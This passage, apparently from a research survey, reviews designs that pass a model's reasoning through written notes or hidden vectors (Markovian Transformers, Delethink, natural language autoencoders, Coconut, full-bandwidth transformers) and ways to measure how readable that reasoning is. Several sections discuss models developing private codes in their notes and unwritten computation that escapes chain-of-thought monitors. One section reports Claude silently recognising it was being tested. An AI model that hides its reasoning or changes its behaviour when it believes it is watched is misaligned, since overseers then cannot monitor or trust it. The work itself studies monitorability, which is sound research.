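Doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly doubles the memory needed, while squaring the vocabulary size also only doubles it. Recall in the trained models followed the predicted curve, though the researchers had to adjust a constant for the full Mamba design.

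They measured recall across sizes, but in the simplified model recall also measures readability, because each cell of the projected table is the score the model would give that value if asked for that key. When the state is too small, the interference between pairs that causes wrong answers also blurs the table. For this kind of memory, a smaller state should therefore be harder to read, unless it also has less to store.

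Size can also change the method a model learns. Arora and colleagues varied the width of their models from 16 to 256, which changes the size of Mamba's state too. The best Mamba did its lookup in the second layer at width 32, but in the first layer at widths of 64 and above. An explanation of a small model may therefore not hold for a larger one of the same design.

The projection is also harder to apply to a large language model. In the recall task, every key and value is a single token, so the vocabulary lists everything the state might contain. The deeper layers of an 8-billion-parameter model receive vectors that earlier layers have built from many words. An inspector would have to work out what those vectors represent before looking for them in the state.

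## Written notes as the only memory: Markovian Transformers and Delethink

An inspector can read Mamba's state only after working out what the directions in it represent. Written notes can be read without this step, but they are the whole state only if the model can't look back at anything else. Markovian Transformers and Delethink each remove some of the model's access to earlier text, so that it has to work from its own notes. Both take the term "Markovian" from probability theory, where it describes a process whose next step depends only on its current state.

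### Answering without sight of the question

In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (2024), Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues trained language models to answer questions in two stages. The model first reads the question and writes a text of limited length. The software then removes the question, and the same model predicts the answer from the text alone.

In one question, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the model must find the difference in weight. After training, the model wrote that 120 / 10 = 12 and 120 − 12 = 108, then stated the answer.

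The reward compares the trained model with a frozen copy of the original. Let $z$ be the text that the trained model writes, $z'$ the text that the original writes, and $a$ the correct answer. Then

$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid z) - \ln \pi'(a \mid z')$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi'$ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the answer after reading their own texts. If these are 0.6 and 0.15, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. The training objective is to make the average reward as high as possible. Nobody grades the steps, so a text earns reward only by making the correct answer easier to predict.

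For each question $q$, the model writes several texts, and the training program rescales their rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With $A$ for the rescaled reward and $u_\theta(z \mid q)$ for the probability of writing text $z$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = -A\,\ln u_\theta(z\mid q)\;-\;A\;+\;0.1\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u_\theta\,\|\,u')$$

The first term treats $A$ as a constant and makes better-than-average texts more likely. The second trains the model to get the answer from what it has written. The third is a penalty that keeps the text close to ordinary language by comparing the trained model's word probabilities with those of the original model, $u'$. If the trained model gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the original model gives it 0.3, each use of the word adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the divergence. If the original model gives it 0.0006, each use adds ln 1000 ≈ 6.9.

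The table shows accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, with the capacity of each text in brackets. The last column is for a similarly trained model that could still see the question when it answered.

| Task | Limit on the text | Original model | Trained, question hidden | Trained, question visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 15 numbers | 150 tokens (2,545 bits) | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 100 tokens (1,697 bits) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
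| SVAMP (short word problems) | 50 tokens (848 bits) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 50 tokens (848 bits) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 150 tokens (2,545 bits) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average. Most of that drop comes from MMLU, perhaps because its questions can be long and the text has to repeat whatever the answer depends on. On GSM8K, the training method may explain much of the gap, since the model reached 62.2% with the question hidden when Viteri and colleagues trained it without the second term of the loss.

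The large gains over the original model come partly from using the limited space for notes better. On the frog question, the original model restated the problem, set up the equation 10x = 120 and stopped before solving it. On the addition task, it filled its 150 tokens with general advice about adding numbers.

### Damaging the text

If a model relies on its text, damaging the text should lower its accuracy. Viteri and colleagues deleted random tokens, replaced characters or digits, and cut off the beginning or the end, at five levels from 20% to 100%. They compared a model that couldn't see the question when answering with one that could. On average, the model without the question lost 25.0 points more accuracy on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU, but 1.5 points less on addition.

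The first four results follow largely from the design, since a model that can see the question can fall back on it. The addition result is more informative. Replacing 20% of the characters eliminated about half of each model's correct answers, apparently because adding 15 numbers requires a written running total whether or not the model can see the question. A hard enough task can therefore make the text necessary even without a bottleneck.

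### The private-code objection

The bottleneck guarantees that information passes through the text, but not that a person will understand it. The same model writes and reads the notes, so training could in principle give ordinary-looking words a private meaning. The damage test can't rule this out, because damaging the notes would also ruin a private code.

Viteri and colleagues reply that the penalty discourages unusual wording, and that a model that already writes fluent English will learn plain reasoning more easily than a code. The penalty leaves less room for a code but can't rule one out, because many different texts are about equally ordinary.

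Their evidence comes from giving Llama's GSM8K texts to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, and measuring the probability each assigned to the correct answer. As training made the texts more useful to Llama, they also became more useful to the other three models. GPT-2 is much smaller and older than Llama, and Viteri and colleagues argue that it couldn't decipher a sophisticated private code.

This is good evidence that the texts express the answer in plain language, but weaker evidence about the steps. The frog text ends with the answer, so GPT-2 could do well by repeating the last number. In a second test, which avoids this problem, Mistral read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote 50 tokens of notes and then had to predict the next 100 tokens of the article. The notes are too short to contain the passage, but they still became more useful to Llama as training went on. However, this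 task needs little reasoning. In a printed example from Llama's own training on it, the notes mostly repeat the start of the article.

Viteri and colleagues claim only that the text is enough to produce the answer. A model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write steps to fit it, though they think the length limit and the penalty make this unlikely. They have not yet tested whether people can follow the texts.

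### One chunk boundary in Delethink

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, used written notes to reduce the compute needed for long reasoning. Their method, Delethink, divides the reasoning into chunks and deletes most of the earlier text before each new chunk. They trained R1-Distill 1.5B, a small reasoning model, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer within the length limit and 0 otherwise.

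In the main setup, the first boundary works like this:

1. The model reads the question and writes up to 8,192 tokens. If it finishes its answer, the process ends.
2. Otherwise, the software stops it and adds the first 100 tokens it wrote to the question, because they may contain a plan.
3. The software keeps the last 4,096 tokens, deletes the rest of the reasoning and clears the key-value cache.
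4. It builds a new prompt from the extended question and the 4,096 tokens it kept.
5. The model processes this prompt from scratch and writes up to 4,096 more tokens.

At later boundaries, the 4,096 tokens that the software keeps are exactly the ones the model wrote in the chunk that just ended. The model can therefore see a result from one chunk during the next, but not after that unless it writes the result again. With a maximum of five chunks, the model can write 8,192 + 4 × 4,096 = 24,576 tokens.

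Delethink clears the cache at the boundary so that only text carries over. In models with sliding-window attention, the cached keys and values of recent tokens can still carry information from older tokens that have left the window. Delethink recomputes the keys and values without the deleted text.

### Why compute grows linearly

In full attention, each new token consults every earlier token, so writing $T$ tokens in one piece takes about $T^2/2$ lookups. In Delethink, each chunk fills a context of $C$ tokens, which takes about $C^2/2$ lookups, and adds $C/2$ new tokens to the reasoning. Writing $T$ tokens takes about $2T/C$ chunks, so the total is

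$$\frac{2T}{C}\times\frac{C^2}{2} = TC$$

Since $C$ is fixed, doubling the length of the reasoning doubles the number of lookups in Delethink but quadruples it in full attention. For 98,304 tokens and $C$ = 8,192, Delethink needs about 0.8 billion lookups and full attention needs about 4.8 billion.

The other layers do a fixed amount of work per token, and Delethink processes most tokens twice, once when the model writes them and again when it reads them back. As a result, Delethink needs slightly more total arithmetic below about 30,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it needs 17 times less.

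Delethink trains faster even at shorter lengths, because its cache stays small and each processor can work on more texts at once. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, one training step took 215 seconds, compared with 248.5 for ordinary reasoning. For reasoning that averages about 95,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training on one H100 processor would take 7 months with Delethink and 27 without it. They based this estimate on the time for a single step, since they didn't have the resources to train the ordinary version at that length.

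### Accuracy against ordinary long reasoning

After training with a limit of 24,000 tokens, Delethink did better than ordinary reasoning on three sets of competition problems and roughly matched or slightly beat it on science and coding questions. A model trained with ordinary reasoning of up to 8,000 tokens scored 5.5 points lower than Delethink, so the extra length mattered.

The two methods differed more when the researchers let the models continue past their training limit. Delethink kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, while ordinary reasoning levelled off. After another 150 training steps with a limit of 96,000 tokens, Delethink scored 49% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and its solutions averaged 36,000 tokens.

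The models already had much of this ability before any Delethink training. The table compares the accuracy of ordinary reasoning of up to 32,000 tokens with that of Delethink in models that had never encountered a chunk boundary. Each cell gives ordinary reasoning first, then Delethink.

| Untrained model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
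| R1-Distill 1.5B | 29.3% / 37.2% | 23.6% / 29.5% | 33.9% / 34.6% | 19.2% / 19.9% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 54.4% / 64.1% | 40.5% / 47.1% | 50.7% / 50.2% | 37.9% / 39.7% |
| R1-Distill 14B | 68.9% / 71.8% | 52.8% / 52.5% | 55.6% / 57.5% | 51.5% / 52.2% |

Part of the gain probably comes from longer reasoning, since deleting text alone is unlikely to make a model better at mathematics. Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that a model that always sees a short context behaves as though it has plenty of room left and so stops less often. Consistent with this, a model they had trained on ordinary reasoning gained nearly four points on the 2025 AIME when they ran it in chunks, almost as much as it had gained from its training.

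### How much the notes can hold

With Llama 3's vocabulary, the 4,096 tokens that Delethink carries over hold up to 4,096 × log₂ 128,256 ≈ 69,500 bits, or 8.7 kilobytes. R1-Distill 1.5B has a different vocabulary, which changes the result slightly. The state of the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet is about 5,800 times larger. In a model with the cache of Llama 3.1 8B, a full context of 8,192 tokens would take 8.6 billion bits, so clearing the cache and keeping only the text of the 4,096 tokens would shrink the memory by a factor of more than 100,000.

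Readable notes hold even less because their wording is predictable. If each token carried one bit that the reader could not have guessed, the 4,096 tokens would carry 4,096 bits.

Mathematics problems seem to need little carried text. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, the accuracy of R1-Distill models without Delethink training hardly changed when the researchers cut the carried text from about 7,000 tokens to 1,000. With chunks of 4,000, the 7-billion-parameter model did better on most tasks when it could carry more text, and with chunks of 2,000, models almost never finished. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model built for much longer contexts, benefited from more carried text even with chunks of 8,000.

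Aghajohari and colleagues chose crosswords as a harder test because the solver has to keep every word it has found. Two larger models without Delethink training, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS 120B, solved 7 × 7 puzzles about as well in chunks as with their full text, but did worse on 14 × 14 puzzles. The researchers suggest that the grid and its entries can become too long for the carried text. But a filled 14 × 14 grid takes only about 930 bits to record, even if every square can hold any letter or be blank. It seems more likely that the models didn't copy their words forward before the earlier text was dropped, which training might correct.

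### Cheap length is not the same as readable reasoning

Viteri and colleagues want a text that carries the reasoning. Aghajohari and colleagues want reasoning to continue using little compute, so Delethink keeps the question visible in every chunk. Because a model that loses its notes can start again from the question, the text carried between chunks need not contain everything behind the answer.

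Aghajohari and colleagues also switched off the penalty for moving away from the original model's language, because recent work had found that training goes better without it. Their reward depends only on the final answer, so nothing in the training keeps the notes readable except the model's existing habits. Those habits do help, since the models could already continue across chunk boundaries using ordinary reasoning text before Delethink training. But the researchers speculate that limited space might teach a model to use tokens that "encapsulate broader ideas", though perhaps only in much larger training runs. Such shorthand would help Delethink but make the notes harder for a person to follow. The researchers report no test of whether a person or another model can follow the notes after training.

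The deletions still help an inspector, because anything from an earlier chunk that affects a later one has to pass through about 4,200 tokens of text, whereas a model that passes on hidden vectors instead of words leaves no text to check. But within a chunk, the model can use its full cache and do much computation between one written word and the next, which is what opaque serial depth measures.

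### Text between a hidden vector and its reconstruction

Anthropic has used a text bottleneck to describe what is happening inside an existing model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, take one hidden vector $h$ from a middle or late layer of a target model. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns the vector into a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error

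$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the vectors.

This work provides direct evidence for the private-code objection. In some early runs, which started from plain copies of the model, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved, so the text was carrying information that no person could read. To prevent this, the researchers now first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and add a penalty like the one in Markovian Transformers.

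Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tested the descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, reordering their points and translating them into French. Each change made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. This is a better test for a hidden code than damaging the text or using a second reader, because it keeps the meaning but would break a code that depended on the exact wording. They still think it likely that enough further training would produce a hidden code.

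In Markovian Transformers and Delethink, the model reads its notes and continues from them, so changing the notes can change the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work for general readers, explains that the target model stays frozen while separate copies write and read the descriptions. The descriptions are not the target model's own reasoning, because it never sees them and would give the same answer without them.

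The verbalizer is also a large language model, so it can infer things that the vector doesn't contain, and nobody can trace a statement back to a particular part of the vector. Some of its statements are false. In its description of a text about Korean historical records, for example, it named a specific source that the text didn't mention. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. The verbalizer was right about broad themes more often than about details, and claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

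A causal intervention shows that the descriptions capture something the target model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to ones about a mouse, turned both versions of the description back into vectors, and added the difference to the target model's internal vector. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. They had to change the internal vector because editing the description alone would not have affected the target model.

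These descriptions can reveal things that a chain of thought leaves out. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs in 16% of cases that the model recognised it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. In real conversations, the rate was below 1%. The true rate is unknown, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use such figures only to compare situations. The method also takes too much compute for routine monitoring. Each vector takes hundreds of tokens to describe, so covering every token in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

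## Hidden vectors passed from step to step: Coconut and the full-bandwidth transformer

Delethink and Markovian Transformers pass a model's results on as text tokens, each of which carries at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. The hidden vector from which the model chooses each token may have 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits per number, it can hold 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as many as the token. An ordinary transformer doesn't pass this vector on to the next step, but the designs in this section feed such a vector back into the model, either in place of the token or alongside it.

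The vector has room for 65,536 bits, but the model may not use all of them. Designers often add noise to the vector during training to keep the model stable, so the last digits of each number can't carry reliable information. For example, if a number ranges from −1 to 1 and the noise shifts it by up to 0.02 either way, only about 50 levels remain distinct, or 5.6 bits instead of 16. The vector also contains no new facts about the text, because the model computed it from words it had already read. It helps because the bottom layer can use a result from the top layer at the next step. In an ordinary transformer, only the chosen word passes from the top layer back to the bottom, which is the limit on state tracking that Mozer and colleagues described.

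### Coconut replaces written steps in stages

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". A marker after the question switches the model out of writing words. The hidden vector from the last layer, called a continuous thought, then becomes the next input in place of a word. After a fixed number of thoughts, another marker switches the model back to text.

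Nobody knows what the right vectors would be, so training starts from written solutions and removes their steps in stages. With two thoughts for each written step, a three-step solution changes like this:

| Stage | What follows the question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Step 1, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 1 | 2 thoughts, step 2, step 3, answer |
| 2 | 4 thoughts, step 3, answer |
| 3 | 6 thoughts, answer |

The loss covers only the remaining text, so a thought is trained to make that text easier to predict and doesn't have to reproduce the step it replaced. Each thought depends on the one before it, so $n$ thoughts require $n+1$ passes through the model in sequence, which makes training slow.

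Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on two sets of logic problems with made-up words, ProntoQA and ProsQA. In ProntoQA, the model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a chain of rules. ProsQA requires finding a path through a network of statements with many misleading branches.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
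| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Same stages, no thoughts | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Same stages, pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |

Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than written steps on ProsQA while generating 14 tokens instead of 49. The last two rows show that almost all of this gain came from the staged training. Pause tokens did nearly as well as the thoughts, even though a pause token is the same every time and so adds computation without passing a vector back to the model's input. The vectors made a clear difference only on GSM8K, where Coconut scored ten points higher than pause tokens but nine points lower than written steps.

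### Whether later thoughts overwrite earlier ones

Farhan and Chaudhary (2026), in *Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?*, argue that Coconut loses facts because each pass overwrites the hidden vector from the previous one. They measured the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) between the vector from the first pass and those from later passes. By the sixth pass, the similarity had fallen to 0.126, which they describe as an 87% information loss.

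However, cosine similarity doesn't measure information. In the two-unit parity network, the vectors (0, 1) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 0, yet both record that the number of 1s is odd. Coconut also keeps its earlier thoughts, because Hao and colleagues give each thought its own position in the sequence, where later steps can attend to it.

Accuracy is more direct evidence. Farhan and Chaudhary tested Coconut and a model with written steps on 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. Coconut gave the exact answer to 10.4% and the other model to 11.0%, a difference of three questions. On ProsQA, the accuracy of their Coconut model fell from 95% to 92% when the last written step was removed. But Hao and colleagues, who trained for 50 rounds rather than Farhan and Chaudhary's 20, reached 97.0% at that stage, so the fall may come from too little training.

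As a remedy, Farhan and Chaudhary added a memory vector $c$ that lasts through all the passes. At each pass the model computes three gates from its hidden vector $h_t$, with values between 0 and 1: $r_t$ for reading, $f_t$ for forgetting and $w_t$ for writing. It then computes

$$h'_t = (1-f_t)\odot h_t + r_t\odot c_{t-1}, \qquad c_t = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(c_{t-1} + w_t\odot h'_t)$$

where LayerNorm rescales the vector and $h'_t$ becomes the next input. This raised the HotpotQA score from 10.4% to 14.0%, or 18 more questions. When the model stopped writing to memory after the second pass, it still scored 13.2%, so most of the benefit came from what it had stored early. With no writing at all, it scored 8.8%.

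Each of these scores comes from a single training run of a 124-million-parameter model. The memory also raised GSM8K accuracy from 31.4% to 34.0% and ProsQA accuracy from 92% to 96%, but Hao and colleagues reported slightly higher scores, 34.1% and 97.0%, for Coconut without the memory. The similarity at the sixth pass also rose, to 0.216, but this is weak evidence because adding old vectors to new ones can make them more alike whether or not the model uses what they contain. Coconut may well lose facts over many passes, but these experiments don't establish that it does.

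### The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the word and adds the vector

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, kept the written word and fed the vector back with it. Let $e_t$ be the vector that represents the word the model has just chosen and $h_{t-1}$ the top-layer vector from which it chose that word. The next input is

$$u_t = (W^H h_{t-1})\odot\sigma(W^G e_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, so the word controls how much of each part of the vector gets through. The model has about 1 billion parameters, 24 layers and a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens. A word carries at most 16.6 bits from one step to the next, while the vector has 1,536 numbers, or 24,576 bits at 16 bits each. The model as a whole still has an unbounded state, because its key-value cache grows as usual.

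Exact training would have to go through the text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues avoid this by running the model over the whole text several times. The first pass uses only the tokens. Each later pass takes the top-layer vectors from the previous pass, shifts them one position to the right, combines them with the tokens and processes all positions at once. In a run on 200 billion tokens, 75% of training used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three. Without the three-pass training, the feedback became unstable beyond two passes. At 400 billion tokens this mix was not enough, and the researchers had to add more passes near the end of training.

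*Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) reports that its model matches or approaches ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The model therefore needs less training text, but not necessarily less computation, since the more compute-intensive 400-billion-token run took as much computation as ordinary training on 600 billion tokens. On the paper's Hugging Face page, one author says that the team has no scaling-law results and no conclusive answer on how best to use training compute.

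The table gives results for that run after instruction tuning. The two middle columns use the same weights, with the fed-back vector switched off in the first and on in the second.

| Task | Ordinary, 400B tokens | Full-bandwidth, vector off | Full-bandwidth, vector on | Ordinary, 1,000B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 47.4% |
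| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (coding) | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% |

Switching on the vector raised scores by 0.7 to 3.6 points, so the model uses it. Running the prompt through the model a second time, with its own vectors added, raised scores further on three of the four tasks.

If the vector carries intermediate results, the model should need fewer words. Wang and colleagues found shorter reasoning mainly before instruction tuning and without worked examples in the prompt. They suggest that worked examples and tuning data, which come from ordinary written reasoning, teach the model to write everything out again. For the base model, the average MATH-500 solution shrank only from 620 to 607 tokens, and the average HumanEval program grew from 132 to 138. The August abstract of *Full-bandwidth transformer* claimed shorter reasoning at equal or better accuracy,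 but the revised abstract limits the claim to cases without worked examples or instruction tuning.

One experiment suggests that the model makes little use of long chains of vectors. Wang and colleagues took four solutions, averaging 420 tokens, that the model had written one token at a time, and recomputed its cache from the text in parallel passes. Three passes were enough for the model to predict the same next token as in the original run at 99.88% of positions. Three passes can send a result back to the input at most twice, whereas the original run could have done so hundreds of times.

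### Other places to take the vector from and put it back

The top layer prepares the choice of the next word, so it may not be the best source for the vector that is passed on. Two other designs take the vector from a lower layer. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) sends it to every layer at the next token, while *T2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sends it to a single middle layer.

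| | Full-bandwidth transformer | Latent Recurrent Transformer | T2MLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the vector | Top layer | One chosen high layer | One chosen middle layer, plus the vector carried from before |
| Where it enters | The input, combined with the word | Keys, values and residual stream of every layer | Before one earlier middle layer |
| Parallel training | Mostly one pass, some batches with two or three | One full pass, then odd positions, then even ones | One full pass, then 16 refinements through the middle layers |
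| Cost of training | 1.28 to 1.5 times the computation | About 2 times the computation | 2 to 4 times the time |
| Slowdown in use | 2.3% | 9% | Up to 8% |

The Latent Recurrent Transformer recomputes the odd positions before the even ones, so each even position can use the vector just improved at the odd position before it. If the model recomputed all positions at once, every vector would come from the previous pass.

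Huang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters. Even with the extra pass counted as part of the training computation, their design predicted text better than ordinary transformers that used the same amount of computation. It also matched a model that runs its layers three times for every token. Cai and colleagues caution that, with equal training time, an ordinary transformer could beat their 135-million-parameter model on standard language tests.

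T2MLR gives the best evidence on where the vector should go. With equal numbers of parameters and training tokens, the ordinary 135-million-parameter model averaged 42.8% on seven tests, a model that fed the vector from layer 18 back to layer 13 averaged 44.1%, and one with a loop around all 30 layers averaged 43.4%. Cai and colleagues attribute the shorter loop's higher score to the middle layers, where much of a transformer's abstract processing seems to take place. The differences are small, and the team has not yet measured how much results vary between training runs. They also added the loop to an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model. After a short period of mathematics training, it scored 39.9% on GSM8K and 18.0% on MATH-500, compared with 35.8% and 12.8% for the same model trained without the loop.

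T2MLR combines this loop with lookup in the cache, which helps when a task requires both state tracking and recall. In one test, a four-layer model had to track the order of five objects as they were shuffled and look up the random four-character string assigned to each order in a dictionary given at the start. T2MLR was almost perfect up to the training length of 32 shuffles, while a transformer and an LSTM failed to learn the task.

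A design can use more than one source of feedback. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) sends back the outputs of individual parts of the previous token's layers as well as the final vector. Wang and colleagues say nobody yet knows which kind of feedback works best at large scale.

### The Bottlenecked Transformer rewrites the cache

Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *Bottlenecked Transformers*. They argue that a transformer already carries too much information from the past and would generalise better if it kept only what helps predict later text.

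Their argument uses the information bottleneck, a theory of what a good summary should keep. If $X$ is the text so far, $Y$ the next reasoning step and $Z$ the model's memory, the best memory minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how much prediction is worth. For example, suppose a model has added three numbers between 0 and 99 and only needs their total from now on. The three numbers take about 20 bits to store, but the total takes at most 8.2.

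Oomerjee and colleagues prove that the usual training objective is a lower bound on a total that includes both kinds of information. They conclude that training makes the cache keep as much of the input as possible. The proof doesn't quite establish this, because raising a lower bound on the total doesn't guarantee that each term in it grows.

Their model has a second, smaller transformer called the cache processor. Every 16 tokens, it adds a correction to every key and value in the cache, and the model discards the old versions. The processor can read the whole cache at once, so it can change an early entry based on later text. The cache keeps its full length, so any compression has to be in what the numbers represent. The loss doesn't directly reward compression, but the researchers expect the random noise in training to produce it.

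They tested this on very small models. Each cell in the table gives accuracy first on problems as hard as those in training, then on harder ones.

| Model | Multiplication | Polynomials | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 4M parameters | 80.2% / 4.9% | 43.0% / 0% | 76.5% / 0.2% |
| Ordinary, 16M parameters | 80.2% / 2.4% | 44.4% / 0% | 80.9% / 0.9% |
| 4M with 2.8M cache processor | 98.2% / 19.2% | 81.7% / 13.5% | 80.5% / 0.6% |
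| 4M with 0.7M processor, cache limited to 256 tokens | 84.1% / 9.7% | 52.9% / 0% | 80.6% / 0.4% |

The processor helped a lot with arithmetic but did no better on Sudoku than a larger ordinary model. The last row shows the only version with a bounded state. That version did much worse on arithmetic than a model with the same small processor and an unlimited cache, which scored 97.1% on multiplication and 87.6% on polynomials at the training difficulty.

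A later version of the design rewrites the cache at the end of each line of reasoning, changing only the recent entries and the few older ones that receive the most attention. Oomerjee and colleagues tested it with four existing language models on seven mathematics benchmarks and report gains of up to 6.6 points. The results are good evidence for letting a model revise its memory, but they don't show that the gains come from forgetting, because the processor also gives the model extra computation.

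### What the vectors reveal

A model's output layer normally turns its last hidden vector into word probabilities, and researchers can apply the same layer to a continuous thought. When Hao and colleagues did this with the first thought in a mathematics problem, they found intermediate values from the calculation. They also made the model return to text after one or two thoughts on a ProsQA problem and measured the probability of each next concept. After one thought, the most likely was "lempus", at 0.33. After two, the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from a different first step. They interpret this as a breadth-first search, in which the vector keeps several paths open until the model can rule some out.

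The probabilities don't show that the search takes place in the vectors, because any uncertain language model spreads its probability over several continuations. A model can also do this task without feeding any vector back, since one that used pause tokens instead solved 96.6% of ProsQA problems.

Vectors are easier to decode if training ties them to written steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a method called CODI, which trains a model to match, at certain points, the hidden states of a teacher that writes out its reasoning. In 2026, researchers trained each vector in a looped transformer to predict a token from the written solution, and at 3 billion parameters the model performed as well as ordinary written reasoning. Projecting its vectors onto the vocabulary recovered the written steps, but the training had rewarded this, so the result doesn't show whether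 vectors trained without such targets can be read. The projection also recovered valid alternative steps, which is more interesting because they were not the targets. But recovering a step doesn't show that the answer depends on it.

In the other designs too, finding a fact in a hidden vector doesn't show that the model uses it. Farhan and Chaudhary compared their memory vector with the vectors for individual words. For a question about who founded a township in Pennsylvania, the memory vector was very similar to the one for "Penn" (0.806), and the model correctly answered "William Penn". They give three examples like this, all chosen because the model with memory was right and plain Coconut was wrong.

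Wang and colleagues trained probes on the full-bandwidth transformer's activations at the last token of a text to recover a fact stated early in it. At the input to the first layer, the probes were right at least 99.6% of the time with the fed-back vector and close to chance without it. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show that the model uses the fact. Their comparison with the vector switched off shows that the vector as a whole affects the answers, but not which of its contents matter. A causal intervention could test this by changing one decoded fact in the vector while keeping the written word the same.

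Wang and colleagues also warn that their design makes chain-of-thought monitoring harder, because the model does more unwritten computation between written steps. They suggest monitors that read the hidden states directly, though researchers would first have to check these with interventions of this kind.

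## Opaque serial depth: measuring the reasoning between readable steps

Wang and colleagues warn that the full-bandwidth transformer does more computation between written words. Opaque serial depth measures this kind of computation by the length of the longest chain of steps that a design allows without readable text. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed the measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). A transformer can work on many tokens in parallel, but it can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to write a token. If a task needs a longer chain of steps, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text.

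### The longest path through a circuit

To measure this chain, we treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, called gates, joined by wires that each carry one number. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a piecewise smooth function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. This is also the number of rounds the computation would take if every gate had its own processor.

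Adding four numbers takes three additions but has a depth of only two, because the first two additions can happen at the same time. In general, a sum of $n$ numbers has a depth of $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output, in which each hidden unit replaces negative values with 0:

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | Replace negatives | Depth |
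|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The definition uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, which need not follow the network's own wiring. It also limits the circuit's size, since otherwise a giant lookup table could replace any network. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, so the published figures are upper bounds, and they can be loose. For example, the small network, with its weights fixed, computes a piecewise linear function of one number, which the rules allow as a single gate, so its true depth is 1. A language model has far too many inputs for this shortcut, but nobody knows how far its true depth is below the bound.

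For a language model, we also mark some points in the circuit as readable. In an ordinary transformer these are the input tokens and every token the model writes. Opaque serial depth is then the longest path from one readable point to the next. A written solution of 10,000 tokens is therefore no deeper than the computation of its last token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, with $T$ for the number of tokens:

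| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At the longest context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
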